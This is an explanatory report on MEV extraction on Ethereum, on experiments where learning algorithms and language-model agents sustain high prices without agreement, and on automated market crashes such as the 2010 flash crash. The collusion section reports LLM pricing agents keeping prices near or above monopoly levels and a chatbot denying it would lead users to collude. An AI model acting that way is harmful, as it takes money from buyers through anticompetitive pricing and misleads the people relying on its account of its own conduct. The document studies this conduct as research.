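| 40 ETH | $186,627 | $16,667 |

If the user sets no limit, a bot with enough capital can take nearly all of the 100,000. A limit of 47.62 ETH would leave the bot no profit, but then any honest purchase that comes first also cancels the user's trade, and the user still pays the network fee. Traders in volatile tokens face this problem constantly, and ESMA notes that buyers of meme coins typically set loose limits, which makes them attractive targets.

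### Arbitrage and the people who supply the pool

Defenders of MEV usually argue that arbitrage keeps prices accurate. Suppose the price of ETH on other exchanges jumps from $2,000 to $2,205. The pool's price depends only on its reserves, so it stays at $2,000 until somebody trades. An arbitrage bot pays in 100,000 dollar tokens, receives 47.62 ETH and sells it elsewhere for $105,000. The pool's price is now $2,205 as well, so the next person to sell ETH there gets a fair price.

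The bot's $5,000 came from the liquidity providers, who deposited the pool's tokens in return for trading fees. The pool sold their ETH at an average of $2,100 when the market price was $2,205. Economists call this cost "loss-versus-rebalancing" because they measure it against an investor who makes the same trades at market prices.

The loss remains even if the price returns to $2,000. A bot then sells 47.62 ETH back to the pool for 100,000 dollar tokens, though the ETH is worth only $95,238. The pool again holds its original 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 dollar tokens. But an investor who had sold 47.62 ETH at $2,205 and bought them back at $2,000 would have made $9,762, the same amount the bots made.

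For a pool worth V and a price change of r, written as a fraction, the loss is

V × (1 + r/2 − √(1 + r))

which is close to Vr²/8 when r is small. The pool in the example is worth $4 million, so a typical daily move of 5 per cent costs its providers about $1,250 a day. A move twice as large costs about four times as much. If the pool charges a fee of 0.3 per cent, ordinary users have to trade roughly $417,000 a day through it to make up for the $1,250.

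If fees don't cover the losses from arbitrage, providers have a reason to withdraw. If they do, the pool's reserves shrink and each trade moves its price further. So although arbitrage gives the next trader a more accurate price, it can make the pool worse for traders in the long run. The defence of arbitrage still has some force, because the loss comes from a pool that offers an outdated price to everyone.

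None of this excuses sandwich attacks. In the example above, the bot moved the price away from the market price before the user traded and partly moved it back afterwards. ESMA's description of MEV as a zero-sum game fits sandwich attacks well, but it is too harsh on arbitrage and liquidation, which ESMA acknowledges benefit other traders and lenders.

### Bidding wars and the risk to the ledger

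*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder, Kell and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term MEV. It stood for "miner extractable value", because miners then did the work on Ethereum that validators do now. The paper documented arbitrage bots that competed for the same trade by raising their network fees, and named these contests priority gas auctions. The queue was public, so each bot could see its rival's bid and repeatedly replace its own with a higher one until a miner closed the block. The researchers measured only trades whose revenue they could calculate, so their figures left out part of what bots earned.

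Suppose two bots compete for an arbitrage trade worth $500. One offers a fee of $50, the other offers $60, and each can gain by outbidding the other until the fee approaches $500. Most of the profit then goes to the miner. The losing bot's transaction can also enter the block, where it fails but still takes up space and incurs a fee. People who aren't trading also pay higher fees because they need space in the same blocks. ESMA reports that such auctions raised ordinary users' costs in 2021, when arbitrage bots multiplied.

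*Flash Boys 2.0* also warned that MEV could undermine the ledger itself. Suppose a validator earns $100 for adding a new block, but somebody else collected $10,000 of MEV from a recent one. The validator might earn more by trying to replace the old block with a version that pays the $10,000 to itself. If this succeeded, the replacement, called a time-bandit attack, could undo payments that people believed were final. ESMA treats the attack as a risk but cites no example of one.

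### Private channels and block builders

Flashbots, a research and software group formed in 2020, moved much of the bidding out of public view. In its MEV-Boost system, searchers submit sealed bids with their bundles, and builders combine the bundles with other transactions into complete blocks. An intermediary called a relay shows the validator only a summary of the most profitable block and what it pays. The relay releases the block's contents only after the validator has committed to the block by signing the summary. Otherwise the validator could copy the searchers' trades and keep the profit.

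Validators have used MEV-Boost for 85 to 95 per cent of Ethereum's blocks since late 2022. It lets even small validators earn MEV without trading skill, by accepting the highest bid. ESMA thinks MEV-Boost also makes time-bandit attacks less likely, because validators no longer focus on MEV themselves.

But it moved the concentration to the builders. According to the studies and press reports that ESMA collected, no builder had more than a fifth of the market between September 2022 and May 2023. In October 2024, two builders, Beaverbuild and Titan Builder, produced 88 per cent of the blocks. A builder with a large share of the market can delay or leave out other people's transactions. ESMA also cites research which found that competition among builders pushes them to secure more MEV, which raises the total.

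Ordinary users can use private channels too. A wallet can send a trade directly to builders, so that bots monitoring the public queue can't detect it. Other exchange designs clear many orders together at one price or encrypt the queue, but these have drawbacks.

### How much users lose

Estimates of total MEV on Ethereum depend heavily on what they include. ESMA compares three:

- Flashbots put the amount that reached validators between September 2022 and June 2024 at about $1.1 billion, which includes ordinary users' tips.
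- EigenPhi, a data firm, counted $963 million in revenue and $417 million in profit from December 2022 to January 2025.
- Sorella Labs arrived at $1.26 billion in revenue since September 2022, including arbitrage with conventional exchanges.

ESMA found little information about the methods behind the EigenPhi and Sorella figures. The Flashbots total is about 0.12 per cent of the money traded on Ethereum's decentralised exchanges in the same period, so the average loss per trade is small. But the losses from sandwich attacks fall entirely on the people attacked.

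In EigenPhi's data, monthly revenue was $16.8 million from sandwich attacks and $20.2 million from arbitrage. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering*, which uses data from the same firm, reports an average of more than 4,400 sandwich attacks a day from October 2022 to September 2024. The sandwich-attack figures imply about $125 per attack, close to the RATO example. EigenPhi also attributed $328 billion of the $666 billion traded on Ethereum's decentralised exchanges in 2022 to MEV, though trading volume is a poor guide to how much block space the bots took from other users.

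*No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent study, examines trades that were supposed to be protected. It searched six blockchains from July 2023 to June 2026 for cases where an address buys a token, somebody else buys it in the same pool, and the address then sells almost exactly what it bought. Because fast traders sometimes produce this pattern by accident, the study kept only bots that had at least 100 such sequences, made a profit on at least 60 per cent of them, and devoted at least a quarter of their activity to sandwich trades.

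| Blockchain | Attacks on protected trades | Bots | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solana | 28,042,725 | 8,631 | $345.2 million |
| Tron | 38,567 | 12 | $642,542 |
| Ethereum (private trades only) | 30,607 | 7 | $254,566 |
| Base | 1,889 | 4 | $2,416 |
| Arbitrum and Monad | 0 | 0 | $0 |

Sandwich attacks are most common on Solana, although the average attack there made only about $12. The number of attacks per day on Solana fell from about 41,000 in the period before January 2025 to about 21,000 after October 2025, when the last of several groups of validators was delisted. ESMA quotes a separate report in which a single program made a profit of $13.4 million from 1.55 million sandwich transactions on Solana in the 30 days to 5 January 2025. That transaction count is hard to compare with the daily attack counts, because each attack consists of at least two transactions.

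Studies disagree about how much attackers profit on Ethereum. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) found 2,932 attacks on private trades in November and December 2024, with profits of $293,786 for the attackers and losses of $409,237 for the victims. That two-month profit exceeds the net profit that Heimbach and colleagues found over three years. Part of the difference probably arises because they filtered out occasional attackers and the bots they included specialise in private trades. Their figures measure what attackers kept, and victims' losses may be considerably larger.

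### How bots reach private trades

All seven Ethereum bots seem to belong to one owner. Heimbach and colleagues found similar code and a shared deployment history, and the bots mostly took over from one another instead of competing. The bots usually could not place their trades right next to the victim's. The median gap between the bot's purchase and the victim's trade was 58 transactions, and almost half of the attacks spread over more than one block. This suggests the owner had only partial information.

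Some of that information probably came from order-flow auctions. These services pass a user's private trade to searchers, who bid for the right to trade immediately after it. The user receives part of the winning bid. The auctions reject bids that would harm the user, but the searchers still learn something about the trade. On Ethereum, 62.7 per cent of the victims appeared in the data of at least one auction.

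Searchers can learn more about a trade by combining data from two auctions, MEVBlocker and MEV-Share. MEVBlocker hides real trades among decoys and removes some of the details. MEV-Share identifies each trade only by a scrambled version of its public identifier. A searcher can scramble the MEVBlocker identifiers in the same way and look for matches. A match shows that the trade is real and may add details that MEVBlocker removed. A third service, Blink, shows approved searchers the whole trade and relies on them not to misuse it. Heimbach and colleagues caution that a trade's appearance in an auction's data doesn't prove the attacker saw it there. They also looked for signs that particular builders had leaked the trades, but no builder stood out.

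Private trades can also become public by accident. Sometimes a validator publishes its block too late and the network discards it, exposing the private trades inside. Heimbach and colleagues found 2,875 trades that bots sandwiched after such an exposure. Some of these trades also appeared in the public queue afterwards, so many bots could compete for them. Bots paid 76 per cent of their gross profit from those trades in fees, and the median attack made the bot one cent. When trades appeared only in the discarded block, bots paid 11 per cent in fees and the median attack made $37.31.

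Competition can therefore remove almost all of the bot's profit, but the user still gets the worse price. Most of the money goes to whoever controls the order of transactions in the block.

A hidden queue does not protect everyone either. On Coinbase's Base network, some bots made money from users whose trades they could predict without seeing them in advance. Tron processes transactions in order of arrival, and its bots appear to win by being faster.

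### What regulators make of it

In traditional markets, a broker who trades ahead of a client's order is usually breaking the law. Defenders of MEV argue that a bot reading a blockchain's public queue is different because everyone can see the queue. ESMA disagrees, because the companies that run private channels, wallets and trading apps can see some users' trades before others can, and a block's author briefly has complete control over the order of transactions in it. ESMA thinks the test for harmful MEV should consider who has better information or more power than the user, as well as whether the strategy counts as arbitrage or front-running.

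The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has been more tentative. Its research note *Review of Maximal Extractable Value & Blockchain Oracles* (Humphry, Avramovic and colleagues, 2024) treats MEV as a source of risk. According to ESMA, the note reports that industry and academics disagree about whether MEV raises market manipulation concerns, and suggests that the answer depends on the context, incentives and outcomes. The EU's main crypto law does not mention MEV or directly address decentralised exchanges, but it requires some firms to report suspicious orders, which may include MEV under the law's proposed technical standards.

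### The Peraire-Bueno case

In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno took about $25 million from sandwich bots in 12 seconds. US prosecutors charged them with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit fraud and conspiracy to launder money. It was the first US criminal case about MEV.

BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum* explains how the scheme worked:

1. The brothers ran a validator, and when its turn came to propose a block they placed eight purchases in the public queue as bait.
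2. Sandwich bots prepared to buy the same tokens first and sell them afterwards. A relay held the block that contained these trades.
3. The brothers' validator signed the block's summary with invalid data. The relay didn't check the data properly and released the contents, but the network rejected the block.
4. The brothers built a second block. It kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait with large sales of the brothers' own tokens, at the price the bots had just driven up.

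The bots ended up with nearly worthless tokens. For signing two blocks, the brothers' validator paid a penalty of about one ether, worth $1,800 at the time according to Protos' *$25 million Ethereum MEV exploit puts ‘Code Is Law’ on trial*.

The prosecutors argued that the brothers had obtained private transactions by fraud. They also said in the indictment, quoted in CoinDesk's *How 2 Brothers Allegedly Cheated a Noxious-But-Accepted Ethereum Practice for $25M* (2024), that tampering with MEV-Boost threatened the integrity of Ethereum for everyone. The defence replied that Ethereum has no central authority and runs on economic incentives, and that the brothers had promised the bots nothing. Coin Center (2025), a cryptocurrency policy group, filed a brief supporting their objections to the idea that a validator commits fraud by failing to be an "honest validator".

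The jury could not agree, and the trial ended without a verdict in November 2025. On 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted the brothers of all charges. Fraud requires a false statement that matters to the person who receives it, and she found none. According to UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in $25M Ethereum case*, she ruled that placing a trade in the public queue does not promise anyone that it will enter a block. The false data in the signature did not influence the relay either, because the relay never checked the relevant fields.

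Clarke described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". According to Protos' *Code is Law*, she ruled only on whether the evidence could support these charges, not on whether the brothers had behaved morally or broken some other law. The case also did not test whether sandwich attacks are legal. The prosecutors treated the bots' owners as victims, although the bots were trying to sandwich other traders when the brothers caught them.

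## Can pricing agents keep prices high without agreeing to?

In tacit collusion, prices stay above the competitive level without any agreement between the sellers. Buyers then lose the usual protection of competition, which is that a seller who charges too much loses customers to a cheaper rival. As Lee (2026) points out in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, antitrust law generally requires an agreement, so tacit collusion is hard to prosecute. In laboratory markets, learning algorithms and language models whose only goal was profit have kept prices high, though not always. Researchers dispute how much of this results from strategy and how much from poor learning.

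### Why a seller might not undercut

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them $1 a unit. In every round, 100 buyers want one unit each, will pay at most $2, and go to the cheaper seller. If the prices are equal, the buyers split evenly. If there were only one round, each seller would want to undercut the other, and the price would fall to about $1.

Repeated rounds can change this. If both charge $2, each earns $50 a round. A seller that charges $1.99 instead gets all 100 buyers and earns $99, but suppose its rival then drops to $1 for good, so that neither earns anything again. Let δ be the weight a seller puts on a dollar in the next round compared with a dollar now. Holding at $2 is worth

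50 + 50δ + 50δ² + … = 50 / (1 − δ)

and undercutting is worth 99. Holding therefore pays if δ is at least 49/99, or about 0.5. At a weight of 0.9, the choice is between $500 and $99. The sellers never need to communicate, as long as each expects a price cut to start a price war.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives a general version of this threshold and shows how it depends on what sellers can observe. If the rival notices a price cut only with probability ρ, the example requires a weight of at least 49 / (49 + 50ρ). That is 0.66 if the rival notices half of all cuts and 0.91 if it notices one in ten. More sellers also raise the threshold. With five, each earns only $20 a round by holding, and the threshold is 0.8.

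This arithmetic shows only that high prices can last. A price of $1 can last just as well, and the theory does not predict which of the two an algorithm will reach.

### Q-learning

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues put the question to an algorithm in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They used Q-learning, a method of trial and error. The algorithm keeps a table with a row for every situation, which here means the two prices charged in the previous round, and a column for every price it could charge next. Each entry estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After each round the algorithm updates one entry:

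new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) · Q(s, p) + α · [π + δ · max Q(s′, p′)]

Here π is the profit it has just earned, s′ is the new situation, and the last term is the highest entry in the new row. The learning rate α sets how far one round can move the estimate. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, an entry of 5.00, a profit of 0.30 and a best next entry of 5.20 give a new entry of 5.04. The algorithm usually charges the price with the highest entry. It sometimes picks a price at random, but less often as training goes on.

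In their market, some buyers prefer one product to the other, so a small price cut does not win everyone. With 100 buyers, seller i sells

qᵢ = 100 · exp((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / (1 + Σ exp((2 − pⱼ)/0.25))

where the sum runs over all sellers, and each unit again costs $1. Two sellers that each respond as well as possible to the other's price end up at $1.47 and earn about $22.30 each. This is the competitive benchmark. A monopolist that owned both would charge $1.92 and earn about $33.70 on each product. The profit-gain index places a result between these two points:

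Δ = (π − πN) / (πM − πN)

where π is the average profit per seller, πN the competitive profit and πM the monopoly profit. An index of 0 means competitive profit and 1 means monopoly profit. A profit of $28 would score 0.5.

Calvano and colleagues found that the algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They also found that the algorithms punished price cuts, a pattern that Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) describe in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. When one algorithm cuts its price, the other responds with low prices, and then both gradually return to the high price over several rounds. According to Keppo and colleagues, prices also stayed high when demand was random, when costs differed and when the number of firms changed.

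Real sellers would find such an algorithm hard to use. Calvano and colleagues counted learning as complete only once the algorithm's preferred price in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. Fish and colleagues also say that a competitor could easily exploit such an algorithm.

### Can slow or faulty learning look like collusion?

An algorithm may charge a high price because it stopped experimenting before it discovered that undercutting is profitable. Lee cites Abada and Lambin (2023) and den Boer and colleagues (2022), who showed that too little exploration can produce results that look collusive. In the two-seller example, suppose both algorithms have drifted to $2 and neither has ever tried $1.99 against a rival at $2. Neither table records the $99 from undercutting, so both stay at $2 even though nobody would punish a cut.

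A Q-learner can easily leave such gaps. The one Keppo and colleagues used picks a random price in round t with probability e^(−0.004t), or about 250 random prices in total. But with 15 possible prices, its table would have 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries.

Buyers pay $2 in both cases, but the price is more likely to last if punishment holds it up, because a seller that undercuts will end up earning less. If the sellers just haven't learned that a lower price would earn them more, the first competitor to try one will profit and keep charging it, and the high price will disappear.

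The punishments that Calvano and colleagues observed are evidence of strategy. But when Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) ran seven standard learning algorithms against each other in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, 20 of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB ended near the competitive price. The algorithms played for 10 million rounds in a market where the cheaper seller gets every buyer. Pairs that learned only from their own profits took a median of about 600,000 rounds to get near the competitive price, so a shorter study would have recorded high prices in many of them. When UCB played against itself, the price stayed near the highest allowed. Q-learning was not among the seven, and the products were identical, so these results don't overturn the earlier ones, but they do show that high prices early in training are weak evidence of collusion.

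### Language models and the wording of a prompt

Language models don't need this training because they already contain a good deal of knowledge about business. Fish and colleagues put GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had designed, in runs of 300 rounds each. In each round, an agent received its cost, up to 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written the round before. It then wrote a new plan and set a price. It was not given the demand formula or told that its rival was a program. Its instructions were to earn the highest long-run profit, and they did not mention collusion.

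The researchers compared two versions of the instructions:

- The first told the agent to explore many pricing strategies but avoid actions that undermine profitability.
- The second told it to explore risky or aggressive strategies as well, and reminded it that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more.

Both versions led to prices above the competitive level in 21 runs each. With the second, the average price was $1.69 and the average profit $28.60, an index of about 0.55. The first led to higher prices and to profits close to the monopoly level. In some runs the price exceeded the monopoly price. Agents with the first version gave the right answer when asked about undercutting, so the reminder about it contained no new information. The result still held in February 2026, when the researchers repeated the first version with GPT-5.2 and got an average price of $1.79.

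An owner could easily make such a change without realising that it affects competition. In a third version of the instructions, the researchers told the agent to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which in theory should weaken collusion. The average price hardly changed, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often. Asking the model directly is no safeguard either. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said no.

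To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in finished runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it set the next price again. This raised the price by 0.039 on average across 3,024 tests. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. These effects are small compared with a monopoly markup of 0.92, and they may be partly due to the researchers also erasing the agent's other notes. But the two kinds of sentence moved the price in opposite directions, which is good evidence that the written plans influence it.

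Retaliation was mild. With the first version of the instructions, an agent's price was on average about one cent lower after its rival's price had been ten cents lower. Suppose both sellers charge $1.80 and one cuts to $1.70 for a single round. The cut raises that seller's profit from about $32.70 to $35.50, and a response of that size would cost it only about $1.10 afterwards. Unless large cuts provoke a much stronger reaction than the average, these agents missed chances to profit by undercutting their rivals. The prospect of a price war may have kept prices high more than retaliation did.

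### What happens when the agents differ

In most of these experiments, every seller runs the same program. Keppo and colleagues tested what happens when sellers differ, using a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1. They ran each combination of agents ten times for up to 1,000 rounds. A "patient" agent weights the next round at 0.95, and a "short-sighted" one at 0. The last column of the table is calculated from the demand formula, assuming both sellers charge the average price.

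| Two sellers | Average price | Above competitive price | Profit-gain index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | $1.80 | 22% | 0.91 |
| Both patient, one a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% | 0.87 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% | 0.49 |
| Both patient, only one sees its rival's prices | $1.58 | 7% | 0.36 |
| Both short-sighted | $1.47 | 0% | 0 |

In an experiment that paired a patient language model with a trained Q-learner, prices never settled and ended 2 to 8 per cent above the competitive level, depending on whether the Q-learner was still updating its table.

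Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile. Differences between agents do reduce it, but an index of 0.36 or 0.49 is still a large transfer from buyers to sellers. Their tests with a newer model, GPT-5-mini, are less reassuring. Two patient agents charged $2.31, well above the monopoly price of $1.92. Pairs that differed in patience or in access to data charged $2.00 and $2.09, still above the monopoly price. These pairs probably also earned more than the two patient agents, whose higher price drove away so many buyers that they lost most of the extra profit.

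Adding sellers also seems to reduce the markup by less than reported. Three patient agents charged $2.00, the price a single owner of all three would charge. Four charged $1.63, and five never settled on a stable price but ended at about $1.51. Keppo and colleagues report the last two prices as 11 and 3 per cent above the competitive level, but they measure both against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price would be lower with more sellers, at $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. Measured against those prices, the markup was about 23 per cent with four agents and 15 per cent with five.

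Lee combined models from different companies in a market with four sellers, using the cheapest version of each and as little reasoning as its settings allowed. He ran each combination 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. The competitive price was $1.33 and the monopoly price $2.05.

| Four sellers | Average price | Profit-gain index | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude | $1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
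| All Gemini | $2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| All DeepSeek | $1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| All GPT | $2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | $2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | $1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | $1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| One of each | $1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

GPT's index was negative because its prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that sellers lost customers, not because it competed. Buyers were worse off than under a cartel. In four of the all-Gemini runs, prices stayed at $3.00, the price every Gemini agent opened with, and the agents earned less than half the competitive profit.

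Mixing models made no significant difference to prices on average. Gemini opened high and tended to pull the other agents' prices up, while the market with one agent from each model was nearly competitive. After Lee corrected for the number of comparisons, most of the differences between individual mixtures could be chance, though the result for the fully mixed market is firmer. In the markets shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, Gemini raised the price, but the DeepSeek agents charged about six cents less and earned more. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude 18 per cent. These low rates are hard to reconcile with the idea that agents keep prices high because undercutting is sure to be punished, and inertia fits these markets better.

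Bichler and colleagues varied how a seller uses the model, again in a market where the cheapest seller gets every buyer. In one set-up, the model set a price every round after reading the full price history, including its rival's prices. Two such agents kept prices so high that buyers received only 15 per cent of the gains from trade. In another, the model saw only a summary of its own results and every 25 rounds chose a set of prices to draw from at random. Buyers then received 95 per cent of the gains. In further tests, in a market like the one Fish and colleagues used, Bichler and colleagues traced most of the difference to the information the model was given. Hiding the rival's price or summarising the history roughly halved the price index, while changing the form of the model's answer had little effect.

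Hiding rivals' prices from agents does not reliably prevent high prices. When the two kinds of agent competed and one had no access to its rival's price, it still learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable, and it raised its price after the other agent did. Prices then moved in cycles, and were lower on average than when the agent had access to its rival's price, but still above the competitive level. This result, like most of the study's results on mixed markets, comes from a single run.

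### Petrol stations, Amazon and securities trading

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied places with two competing stations. Lee reports that margins rose after both stations had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. If the software had merely helped a station judge demand, that station's margin should have risen even when its rival had not adopted it.

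Chen and colleagues (2016) found that automatic repricing was widespread on Amazon, so a substantial share of competition there is between bots, according to *Institutional AI* (2026). Musolff (2022) later documented repricing patterns consistent with tacit collusion. The evidence from petrol stations and Amazon doesn't show that an algorithm taught itself to collude, because a much simpler program can have the same effect. In the two-seller example, suppose one seller's bot matches every price cut before any buyer arrives. A rival that cuts its price to $1.99 then earns $49.50 instead of $50, so it has no reason to cut.

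A learning agent and a simple bot can also reach a high price together. In one run, Bichler and colleagues paired a language model with a bot that raised its price one step after every sale and lowered it one step after every round without one. From the third round on, the model charged the same price as the bot. Both made sales, so the bot kept raising its price, and by round 21 both were charging the maximum.

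Traders can collude tacitly by trading less. If several of them know that a share is too cheap, each purchase pushes its price towards the true value and leaves less profit for the rest. If they all buy less, they can earn more in total, at the expense of the investors who sell to them at too low a price. According to Fish and colleagues, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2024) shows that speculators whose algorithms use Q-learning can sustain profits above the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues also used Q-learning, so the same doubts about slow learning apply here.

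### What carries over to a blockchain

Some features of a blockchain make tacit collusion easier. Trades and posted prices are public, so a rival can detect a price cut within seconds. In the experiments, agents that saw each other's prices usually charged more. Rounds are also short. A trader who would want 5 per cent interest to wait a year values profit in the next block, twelve seconds away, almost as much as profit now. Collusion therefore depends on whether the same rivals will still be there, and hardly at all on how patient the traders are. At one round per block, the 195 rounds that two patient language models needed to settle would take about 40 minutes. The 600,000 rounds that the slower learners needed would take 83 days, unless their owners trained them in a simulation first.

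Open entry, however, makes collusion harder. Suppose two bots repeatedly find the same $500 arbitrage trade and take turns bidding $50 for it instead of bidding each other up. A third bot can take the trade by offering $60, and nobody can keep it out. Bots often pay validators most of what they earn, which suggests that they compete hard for public opportunities. Collusion is more plausible where few firms take part, as in block building, or where only a handful of agents sell the specialised data a buyer wants. Sealed bids add a complication, because they hide a rival's move even on a public ledger.

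Agents could also divide a market instead of raising prices together. *Institutional AI* describes earlier experiments in which firms run by language models with memory came to specialise in different goods without communicating. Trading bots could similarly keep to different pools.

None of the experiments and field studies described here measured collusion between agents on a blockchain. A researcher could get the prices from the ledger, but would also have to estimate what the agents would have charged if they had competed, and find out who owns each agent. Bots that avoid competing with each other may have the same owner, as the seven bots that sandwiched private trades on Ethereum seem to.

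## How can automated markets collapse within minutes?

Programs that each follow a sensible rule can still make a price collapse if each program's actions change the figure that the next one reacts to. The damage is worst when a lender or an exchange forces the sale of people's assets, so they cannot wait for the price to recover.

### The $23 million textbook

In spring 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's lab tried to buy a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how Eisen watched the prices of the two new copies climb until he worked out both sellers' pricing rules.

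Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. A full cycle therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.268

At 27 per cent a day, a price of $135 passes $23 million in about 51 days.

Each seller's pricing rule makes sense by itself. Eisen supposed that profnath owned a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small margin. He guessed that bordeebook had no copy, relied on its better customer ratings to attract an order, and planned to buy the book elsewhere to fill it, so it had to charge more than profnath. If bordeebook had multiplied profnath's price by 1.001 instead, both prices would have fallen by about 0.07% each cycle.

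The price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97.

A falling market can feed on itself in the same way. Suppose each fall of 1 per cent causes sales that push the price down by a further g per cent. An initial fall of 1 per cent then grows to

1 + g + g² + … = 1 / (1 − g)

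per cent. With g at 0.5 the fall doubles, and with g at 0.9 it grows tenfold. At 1 or above, it continues until the sellers run out or new buyers arrive. The formula is only a guide to small falls, but it explains why a market can absorb many shocks and then fail to absorb one that looks no larger. Only g has changed.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour. The country's two market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report that September. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report at length and adds its own analysis of every trade in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. One contract was then worth about $50,000.

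In New York time, the crash went as follows:

- **2:32 p.m.** A mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. The market was already nervous and buyers were scarce.
- **2:41 to 2:44.** The E-mini fell by about 3 per cent. Other traders bought the cheaper futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.
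- **2:45:28.** Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, under 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's software paused trading for five seconds.
- **2:45:33.** Trading resumed, and the price soon began to recover.
- **3:08.** The E-mini was almost back to its earlier level.

The fund's program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. This rule is sensible on most days because high volume usually means that many people want to buy, but that afternoon volume stopped being a good sign of demand. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, traded over 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds before the pause but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to the joint report quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. They were mostly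 passing the same contracts among themselves. A program with a 9 per cent target would respond to those trades by selling about 2,400 more contracts.

The joint report found that the fund's program sold faster as volume rose, selling about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. According to the report, the same fund had earlier taken more than five hours to complete a sale of this size, using people and programs that also considered price and time.

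Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether high-frequency traders were to blame. They identified 16 such accounts from trading over the previous three days, when the accounts made up about a third of all volume. These traders and the slower market makers, which also buy and sell throughout the day, never held more than 6,000 contracts between them. The fund was selling 75,000, so they could not have absorbed the sale even if they had behaved perfectly.

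High-frequency traders did make the fall steeper. Shortly before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further as they did so. In a draft, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that these traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. In a May 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues argued that the traders had contributed by demanding immediate trades ahead of slower participants. Kirilenko and colleagues were more cautious in the published paper, where they found that the traders' pattern did not change when prices fell. This is only a partial defence, because the traders' normal pattern was to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, second by second, which is harmless in a calm market but adds to the pressure in a falling one.

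Others dispute the official account. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the fund's program only posted offers and waited for buyers, which would make it a less likely trigger. But Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the fund's orders were market orders, which execute at once at the best available price. They suspect that the usual arbitrage between the E-mini and an equivalent exchange-traded fund broke down. Easley and colleagues found signs that trading was unusually one-sided hours before the crash. In 2015, US authorities also accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of adding to the pressure that day with large sell orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud the following year. None of this excuses the human decision to sell $4.1 billion of futures without regard to price.

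Investors in individual shares suffered most. Many had placed stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls below a set level. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. The exchanges later cancelled these trades but not those with smaller price differences, so someone whose $40 shares had sold for $20 still lost half their money.

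### Knight Capital: a fault, not a strategy

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on trades it had not meant to make. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the loss to a series of ordinary mistakes.

1. Knight's order-routing software contained an old feature called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. It split a customer's order into smaller ones and counted the shares traded, so that it could stop when the order was complete.
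2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg.
3. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code that reused Power Peg's on-switch. A technician copied it to seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the eighth.
4. On 1 August, customer orders switched on Power Peg on the eighth server. Without the counter, it kept sending orders.

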